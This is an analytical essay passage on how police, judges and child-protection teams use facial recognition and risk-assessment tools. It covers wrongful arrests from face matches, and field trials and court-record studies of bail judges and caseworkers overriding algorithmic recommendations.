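The case of Angela Lipps comes close to a natural experiment because, if the reporting is right, two neighbouring police departments had the same facial recognition match and differed only in how they used it. In 2025, police investigating bank thefts in North Dakota ran a photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI's software, which matched it to Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo's police obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more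 than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Her lawsuit alleges that the detective ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the bank's footage did not have. Fargo has acknowledged investigative errors.

Robert Dillon, a Florida man, makes a similar allegation in his lawsuit. His name appeared on a list of possible matches drawn from a huge state database, and according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, he claims that the investigating officer treated the possible match as a near-certain identification. The ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by June 2026. That count is a minimum, because an innocent person may never learn that police used the software. It also doesn't show how often police misuse a match, because it doesn't include the number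 of searches.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a bad cheque after a face recognition match. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Osorio was at work in Nebraska when someone presented the cheque in Kentucky, and that the detective had told the court only that he found the photograph with "investigative tools." According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." At this stage, he also refused the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from personal liability. The police department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead.

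US Customs and Border Protection built a phone app, Mobile Fortify, from facial recognition technology already in use at official border crossings. At first only Border Patrol agents near the southern border used it, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers now use it to photograph people's faces during arrests and street stops across the country. According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, officials say agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. The new setting is likely to affect accuracy. The complaint in Williams's case cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which algorithms performed far better in conditions like those at an airport boarding gate, with good light and people facing forward, than in conditions like those at a sports event.

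The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says that officers must confirm the app's results by other means and that the results are never the sole or main basis for enforcement, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*. But tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, which draws on the Guardian and 404 Media, reports that some agents treated a scan as final proof of identity or disregarded documents that contradicted it. In one raid, the app returned two names for a detained woman, both wrong. The department says the app uses a high matching threshold and violates nobody's rights.

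The same habit can also lead to a correct result. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports that agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen, and ignored his protests until a scan of his face confirmed his status. The scan helped him, but if the agents trusted the app over his word, they might also do so when the app is wrong.

Many more officers may soon face this choice. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to offer a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Detroit's police could not use the app because their settlement bans mobile face recognition and any use of face recognition to assess immigration status.

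### What officials can find out for themselves

Evidence that a match was wrong was often easy to find. Richardson had time cards, Killinger had a driving licence, and Lipps had a tattoo. An official can also compare a defendant's age with the tool's stated limits, or notice that a score predicts missed hearings when the question is about violence. These checks require time and a clear manual, but no statistical training.

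An official cannot learn from individual cases how often a tool's flags are right. A judge who jails everyone the tool flags as likely to miss a hearing never sees who would have returned to court, and releasing a few of them would not help much. Of ten flagged defendants released, about five should miss a hearing if the flags are right half the time, and about two if they are right a fifth of the time. But even when the flags are right half the time, three or fewer of the ten will miss a hearing in about 17 percent of such groups by chance. The agency has to pool hundreds of cases to tell how often the flags are right.

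A useful validation report would state where and when the researchers collected the data, how they defined the outcome, and what share of the people flagged locally had that outcome. It should also give the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the agency uses, because both change when the cut-off moves. Only the agency or developer can detect a distorted proxy label, since that requires comparing thousands of predictions with other records.

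Statements of intended purpose are more useful when they are specific. The PSA's manual lists groups that courts should not score, and a clerk can check a defendant against that list in a minute. The warning on Williams's report was emphatic but could have appeared on any match. Detroit's new reports must also describe the weaknesses of the particular image, give the date of the matching photograph, and state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If the database holds four other pictures of a man and the software matched only the oldest, an investigator has reason to doubt the match. Police must attach the report to any warrant request, so the magistrate sees it too.

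The report must also explain that if the suspect has no photograph in the database, any match is false, however close the resemblance. The investigator usually has no way of knowing whether the suspect is in the database.

Software can provide some warnings automatically. The simplest is an eligibility check that stops officials from scoring a seventeen-year-old with a tool for adults. Developers can also have the software compare each new case with the training data and warn the official if it finds few similar ones, but they have to decide what counts as similar. The emergency patients whom Alur and colleagues studied fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most of them tiny. If only identical inputs counted as similar, the warning would appear constantly and doctors would soon ignore it. Some tools go further and give no advice when there are few similar cases.

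Such a warning would not help the man with the discharge papers. His record shows a thirty-year-old with two missed hearings and no convictions, and the training data may include hundreds of people like that. Software can recognise unusual combinations only among recorded facts, so a person has to hear about the hospital to know that his case is unusual.

### Questions for the bail judge

A judge could work through the following questions before relying on a score.

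| Question | Who can answer it | Answer in the bail example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers design the tool for this decision? | The judge, from the statement of purpose | Yes, if it is a pretrial tool |
| Did they test it on people like this one? | The judge, for age and legal status; the agency, for local differences | Yes, for a man of thirty; no, if he were seventeen |
| Does it predict what the law asks about? | The judge, if the manual defines the outcome | Only partly, because it counts absences due to illness as well as flight |
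| Are the inputs correct, current and complete? | The judge, with help from the lawyers | Correct, but without the hospital stays |
| Have conditions changed since the last test? | Mostly the agency | The judge may not know |
| How often is this recommendation right here? | The agency | The judge needs a local validation report |

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the judge should normally set the score aside, because nobody has shown that it means anything for this decision or this person. The other questions more often call for an adjustment. For the man of thirty, the score is still a reasonable starting point, but the judge has to consider how much the discharge papers lower his chance of missing court, and whether another illness would justify jailing him at all.

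The answer to the last question could be enough to decide the case. Suppose the court jails anyone whose chance of missing a hearing exceeds 30 percent, but in its latest validation report, only 21 percent of the people its tool marks for detention miss one. The average person with that recommendation is then below the court's own threshold, so the judge has a reason to release the man before opening the discharge papers. The agency should also correct the cut-off, or every judge in the court will have to keep making the same override.

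## Controlled experiments and randomised trials

A judge with enough time, full authority and a clear manual may still use an algorithm's score badly. Ordinary case files rarely show this, because they don't record what the judge would have decided without the score. Experimenters can measure the score's effect on decisions by showing it in some cases and withholding it in others. In a laboratory, they usually also know the right answer to every case.

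### Do people follow the tool?

Much of the early work on risk scores used members of the public. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict how defendants would behave if released. Workers who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor judges of their own accuracy and of the tool's, and using the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. But they had read only short profiles of the defendants and had never met them, so they were unlikely to have useful information that the tool lacked.

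Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias. They compared how readily people followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent prediction from a human expert when other evidence contradicted it. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). This comparison is a narrow test because it would not detect automation bias in someone who accepted both kinds of advice without thinking.

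The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm, with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more cautious. Civil servants may also differ from the public, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

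In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations on hiring and lending. Some recommendations came from an AI system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, though their own biases still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

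The way a tool delivers its advice also affects how people respond. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that people in his experiments relied more on a system over time if it gave direct answers instead of supporting their deliberation. They were also worse at noticing the system's later mistakes, even obvious ones. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Noti and Chen found that people responded more to an algorithm's advice on risk when they received it less often.

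### Giving the tool the same weight every time

An official with private information should follow the tool closely in some cases and depart from it in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people instead settle on a compromise and apply it everywhere. They call this naïve advice weighting. The person's final estimate is

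w × tool's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

where w is the weight on the tool and stays the same from case to case.

To see why this goes wrong, suppose a judge gives the score and their own estimate equal weight, so w is one-half, and jails anyone whose estimated chance of missing court then exceeds 30 percent. The first defendant has a high score because he missed two hearings, but the judge has seen his hospital discharge papers and correctly concludes that his chance is 20 percent. The second defendant has an accurate low score. The judge has no further facts about him but dislikes the way he answers questions.

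| | Tool's estimate | Judge's own estimate | True chance | Judge's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant with discharge papers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Defendant with an irritating manner | 20% | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The judge should have released both men but jails them, trusting the tool too much in the first case and too little in the second.

A different constant weight would not help. The final estimate is 20 + 30w for the first man and 50 − 30w for the second. The judge would release the first man only if w were one-third or less, and the second only if w were two-thirds or more. The two errors always add up to 30 percentage points, so training the judge to trust the tool more would reduce the error for one man but increase it for the other. The judge has to ask in each case whether the disagreement with the tool is based on a fact the tool lacks.

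In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using a constant weight across products, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to use information the algorithm lacked only to decide how far to move from its prediction, and error fell by 34 percent.

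Under this third approach, a bail judge would start from the first man's 50 percent estimate and ask how far the discharge papers should lower it. The judge would leave the second man's estimate at 20 percent because there is no new fact about him. This works only if the judge can admit that an irritating manner is not evidence of whether someone will come to court. The improvement seen in predicting product demand may also not be the same size for bail, where lawyers are involved and a decision could end up in a newspaper headline.

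*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites experimental evidence from Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms more when the algorithms outperform people on average and when they have to decide quickly. Average performance is a sensible guide to how much to trust a tool in general, but a judge cannot use it to tell whether the tool is wrong about a particular defendant.

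### Radiologists and double counting

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed patients with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information that the AI did not use. Varying both makes the experiment closer to an official's situation than one that varies only the advice. The contextual information improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them.

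According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two.

The second mistake, counting the same facts twice, is easy to make in court. Suppose 20 percent of all defendants miss a hearing, but 40 percent of those with two recent missed hearings do. A judge who reads the record should raise the estimate from 20 to 40 percent, which multiplies the odds by 8/3, from 1:4 to 2:3. The judge then sees a score of 40 percent, based on the same two missed hearings. If the judge treats the score as fresh evidence of the same strength and multiplies the odds by 8/3 again, they become 16:9, or 64 percent.

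Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. Automation and human judgement were both useful, but showing people the AI's predictions added negligible value once the AI was deciding selected cases by itself. Courts usually cannot divide their work this way, because the law requires a judge to make every decision.

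In an online experiment, Kenneth Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) prompted participants to think about relevant facts that the model could not observe. The prompts changed how participants combined those facts with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions, and the effect depended on how much participants already knew about the subject. A judge who is reminded that a score omits hospital stays still has to decide how much a hospital stay should change the estimate.

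In an online experiment reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) randomly varied the algorithm that advised participants. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions in an invented scenario. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only where they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone.

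### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the PSA in real bail hearings. They randomised, case by case, whether the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. The recommendation was either cash bail, which requires a deposit before release, or a signature bond, which does not. The latest published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), still uses interim data. According to its 2024 preprint, the data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40 percent of those enrolled in the trial.

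The researchers could calculate the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. They could therefore separate the judge's response to the tool from disagreement that would have existed anyway.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Judge chose a signature bond instead | 195 (57%) | 162 (48%) |
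| Tool recommended a signature bond | 599 | 613 |
| Judge chose cash bail instead | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |
| All disagreements | 284 (30%) | 232 (24%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. When shown the recommendation, the judge still overrode nearly half of those for cash bail in favour of a more lenient decision. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was about 25 percent in both groups, although the tool recommended it for about 36 percent.

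The changes in the judge's decisions did not make them detectably more accurate. Nobody knows how a defendant would have behaved under a more lenient decision, so the researchers tested this by comparing the two groups rather than trying to count every error in either one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000. In the group without the tool, a judge gives 740 defendants a signature bond, and police arrest 160 of them again but not the other 580. In the group with the tool, the judge gives 750 a signature bond, and police arrest 155 again but not the other 595. The judge therefore makes 5 fewer wrong releases with the tool. In each group, an unknown number of defendants, T, would not be arrested again if released, and random assignment means T should be about the same in both. The judge imposes cash bail needlessly on T − 580 defendants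 without the tool and T − 595 with it, which is 15 fewer. T cancels out, so the total reduction of 20 errors can be calculated without knowing T.

In the real data, the differences in missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if, for instance, the judge mentioned a high score in court and the defendant took it as a warning. The researchers also examined the judge's overrides and found no clear sign that the judge chose the right recommendations to override.

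The comparison with the PSA alone is less certain, because no group of defendants had their bail decided by the tool. Where the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would not have, the outcome under the tool's choice is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. They found that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. In the preprint, they also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same inputs as the PSA, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models or a model with access to the full case file.

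Whether the judge is preferable to the tool also depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a wrong release. The preprint's analysis supports preferring the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad for missed hearings, or at least 0.35 times as bad for violent arrests. For someone who thinks a wrong release is three times as bad as needless cash bail, the ratio is 0.33, which is below both thresholds, so the data don't show whether the judge or the tool is better. The data did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

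An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky. The trial's main weakness is that it observed a single judge, who disagreed with the tool in three cases out of ten. A less confident judge might have followed the tool more often, with better or worse results.

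### Child protection teams in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, updated February 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in a large Colorado county. The study covered 4,681 children reported to the county's child protection hotline between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers, from a pool of roughly 170, decided which reports to investigate, and they chose about 30 percent.

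Their tool was closely related to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and predicted the same outcome, with a score from 1 to 20 and an AUC of 0.76. It did not use the new allegation as an input, so the workers always had information that the tool lacked, and they knew it. Managers trained them with contrasting examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would have a low score, yet state law required an investigation. A child with a long history might have a high score even when the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

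The teams could see scores only for randomly selected households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Workers did not have to look at the scores, but they recorded one in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool's designers had used. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the rest. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13 (p = 0.068).

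These results are promising but statistically fragile. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method for combining them. Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the declines was significant at the 5 percent level. The largest effect was a 60 percent drop in the share of children with the most extreme harm, an outcome that was not in the registered plan. New reports to the county and removals to foster care did not change detectably, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on removals.

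### How the teams used the score

The explanation seems to be that teams chose better which children to investigate within each range of scores. They investigated about the same number of children overall and no more of those with high scores.

The best evidence for this comes from the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. The county left most of these families alone, so differences in later hospital visits mainly reflect which children the teams chose not to investigate. Harm to these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had seen the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the children the teams did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11 percent when the teams had seen the score, compared with about 6 percent when they had not. Investigators normally did not know the score, so it is unlikely to have influenced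 what they found.

In their meeting notes, teams that had the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that compare past and present, such as "new" or "prior." Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes included expressions of uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The evidence from the notes is only suggestive, since a team may discuss something without writing it down.

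The tool also seems to have reduced needless investigations of Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm between Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families also appeared to shrink by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software problem and withdrawn it.

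### Would the tool have done better alone?

State law did not allow the tool alone to decide for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills simulated such a group. They assumed that the tool would select the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation. For children whom the workers had investigated but the tool would not have selected, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the tool. Even so, children did slightly better when teams used the tool than when the simulated tool decided alone, unless investigations have implausibly large benefits. The difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the tool helped the teams than that the teams outperformed the tool.

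They also asked whether a rule requiring an investigation for every very high score would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 when they could (p = 0.07). The children whom teams chose not to investigate after seeing the score usually turned out to be in no more danger than average. These high-score cases are the closest the trial comes to directly testing downward overrides, and the teams did well on them.

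According to Grimon and Mills, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) tested a similar tool in another agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often teams investigated. The trial could not detect effects on children because of disruption from the pandemic and a different way of assigning families.

### Why one tool helped and the other did not

| | Dane County | Colorado |
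|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One judge | Teams of about five |
| What the tool used | Nine facts, including age and past convictions | Several hundred facts, mostly from child welfare records |
| Change in decisions | Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points | Same number of investigations, but of different children |
| Effect | No detectable change in accuracy | Less harm on a hospital index |
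| Tool alone, by estimate | More needless cash bail than the judge | Slightly worse than the teams, within the margin of error |

Both tools summarised records that officials could already consult. A summary adds little for a judge, who can read nine facts about a defendant in about a minute, but it might be much more useful to a team with a family's whole history to search. The Colorado workers also knew which information was theirs to supply, and they had to agree on a decision aloud. Grimon and Mills think that both features mattered, but they did not vary either one experimentally, and the two trials differ in too many ways to show which was responsible.

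Reviews of many experiments suggest that results like Colorado's are unusual. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reports that combinations did best on creative tasks such as producing text and images, while AI alone did better on decisions. An older count by Hemmer and colleagues (2021), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, found that people helped by an algorithm performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

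Requiring an official and a tool together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. If an official is right in 70 percent of cases, a tool in 80 percent and the official with the tool in 76 percent, the pair fails, even though the tool made the official more accurate. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that people with an AI's help usually did better than people without it. That comparison matters most to an agency that must by law leave the decision to a person.

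Results varied around this average, with combinations of people and AI tending to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Grimon and Mills cite this to explain their own result, since the Colorado workers, unlike the tool, had expertise about the allegation. The Dane County result fits less well, because the researchers estimated that the judge was better than the tool, yet adding the tool made no difference.

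*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) stresses the value of feedback when people combine their judgement with an AI's. If they find out the correct answer after each case, they can learn how accurate they and the AI are. Bail judges get little of this feedback, because nobody can tell them what the people they jailed would have done if released. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is consistent with the Dane County results and with much of the evidence from court records, which covers many more judges but lacks random assignment.

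### What experiments leave out

Many laboratory tasks give participants the same facts as the tool, or fewer, which makes a good tool hard to outperform, as in Meehl's comparisons of formulas and experts. Green and Chen's online workers were in roughly this position. Such experiments can show that people ignore good advice or accept bad advice, but they measure obedience more than discretion. They do not show that a judge should follow the score after seeing information the tool lacks, such as discharge papers.

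The experiments with radiologists and on product demand avoid this problem by giving people real private information. People used it imperfectly in both, though fairly simple changes helped them use it better in the product demand experiment. But the experimenters chose the private information and guaranteed that it was true. Participants did not have to judge whether information was genuine or relevant, such as whether a discharge paper was forged or whether a mother's presence in the public gallery had any bearing on the case.

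The two field trials included all of that, but neither varied the power to override. Every judge and worker had it, with or without the tool. The trials therefore measured the effect of giving a score to officials who had discretion. Researchers had to estimate by calculation what would happen if those officials still received the score but could no longer override it.

Experiments also need a standard for the right answer, and nearly all of them use accurate prediction or good average outcomes. Suppose a judge releases the man with the discharge papers because he was not at fault for missing earlier hearings. If he then falls ill and misses another, an experimenter will record an error, even if the release was fair.

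## Court records of bail judges' overrides

The Dane County trial followed a single judge. Court records cover many more judges, but they have what economists call the selection problem, because they show who missed court or was arrested again only for defendants whom a judge released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated the missing outcomes and compared 62 bail judges with their tool, using 37,855 cases from a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest risk, about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 54 percent of the detention recommendations and 12 percent of the release recommendations.

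The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a short report that gave the tool's scores and recommendation, along with facts the tool does not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and judges typically asked the defendant nothing. The man with the discharge papers might never have had a chance to mention them in this court.

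### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

Guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released does not work, because the result depends too much on the guess. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranges from 98 percent, assuming none of these defendants would have, to zero, assuming all of them would have.

Angelova and colleagues relied on how the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night with a rotating staff, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the judge a defendant gets is close to random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants on average. If one judge released everybody, that judge's records would show how all defendants behave when free.

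No judge released every defendant, but some came close. Release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested again before their case ended. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if the misconduct rate is 12 percent for judges who release 80 percent of defendants and 13 percent for judges who release 90 percent, the line reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent.

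They repeated this for defendants at or below each of several risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate if the tool alone decided and released everyone up to that score.

| Share of defendants the tool would release | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 69% | 11.5% |
| 84.5% (the tool's actual cut-off) | 13.8% |
| 92% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

Finally, they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

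effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 84.5 percent of defendants and 16 percent of those commit misconduct, compared with 13.8 percent under the tool, the judge's effect is 2.2 percentage points more misconduct. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has an effect of zero, because the formula measures only how well a judge chooses whom to release. This may partly explain why the tool looks better here than in Dane County, where researchers evaluated the PSA at its own cut-off and being harsher than the judge counted against it.

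### Most judges did worse than the tool

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) again give shares of 90 and 10 percent and say that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

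A judge can do worse than chance only by jailing people who are less risky than the people released. The city's judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 people per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have raised that number to about 15, so the 17 people jailed would have added only one or two. Their misconduct rate would have been roughly 9 percent, well below the 15.9 percent among those released.

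That 9 percent is very uncertain. It depends on the 14.7 percent at the end of the extended line, which has a standard error of 1 point. An error of that size changes the estimate for jailed defendants by about 6 points. The researchers' own checks show the same weakness.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
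| Line fitted mostly to the most lenient judges | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed hearings only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |

In every version, at least three-quarters of the judges did worse than the tool. The share who did worse than chance ranges from 14 to 92 percent, so the claim about chance is much less certain than the claim about the tool. For missed hearings, the risk in the bail example, only a fifth of judges did worse than chance.

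The 90 percent is also an estimate. In the raw figures, 76 percent of judges did worse than the tool, but the researchers corrected for luck, which can make judges with few cases look better or worse than they are. Luck does not explain all the differences between judges. A judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the tool's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in later cases.

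A better tool would probably have outperformed the judges by more. When Angelova and colleagues gave the same inputs to a more sophisticated algorithm, its misconduct rate was 0.4 percentage points lower on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

### What the better judges did differently

The data are too noisy to identify the successful 10 percent of judges reliably, which would be a problem for any court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool. The researchers therefore compared a wider group, the 19 judges most likely to beat the tool, with the other 43. On average, the misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's for the 19 judges and 3.5 points above it for the rest.

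The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the 19 who did, though patterns in a group of only 62 judges are not very reliable.

Both groups also treated the tool's inputs similarly. Angelova and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed their own predicted decisions, while the others underperformed theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mainly from private information, which is V in the earlier model.

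Other things being equal, an out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 percentage points with the weaker judges and 3 points with the better ones, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges also gave too little weight to more useful warnings, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness.

They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The report did not cover a defendant's finances, so a judge who set bail at $5,000 had to guess whether the defendant could raise the deposit. The better judges more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of the better judges' success came from helping defendants rather than from choosing the right ones to release.

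In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance use and financial resources when deciding whether to impose money bail, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race. These answers fit the court data, but 28 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

The researchers also studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. A different judge had usually released that person, so the judge hearing the case learned almost nothing from it about the next defendant. Yet judges' overall release rate fell by about 5 percentage points over the following four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. It appeared among the weaker judges and not the better ones, although the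 difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, and misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall.

### Misconduct as the only goal

Like most of the experiments, this method evaluates a release only by its outcome. That is reasonable in this city, where the law lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. But a judge who also had other aims, such as sparing people who were not at fault, could look unskilled in the data.

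Angelova and colleagues looked for such hidden goals by repeating the analysis for defendants grouped by race, age, education and type of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool, so the main result is unlikely to come from judges favouring, say, young defendants. The analysis would not detect sympathy for individual circumstances, such as a hospital stay or a dying parent, because these occur in all of the groups.

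Racial fairness does not explain the result either. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about two-thirds of the judges had a larger gap between white and non-white release rates than the tool would have had. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps.

It is harder to say how far the findings apply elsewhere, because they come from one city and from a simple points system that the city had built and tested on its own defendants. A judge using a tool poorly suited to local defendants would have more errors to correct, and a judge who heard from lawyers on both sides would have more information than a page of notes.

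### Sharing the blame

After a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge may become stricter because they fear bad publicity rather than because they misjudge the risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, raises this possibility about the city's judges, and her own study of Kentucky suggests that recommendations can protect a judge from blame.

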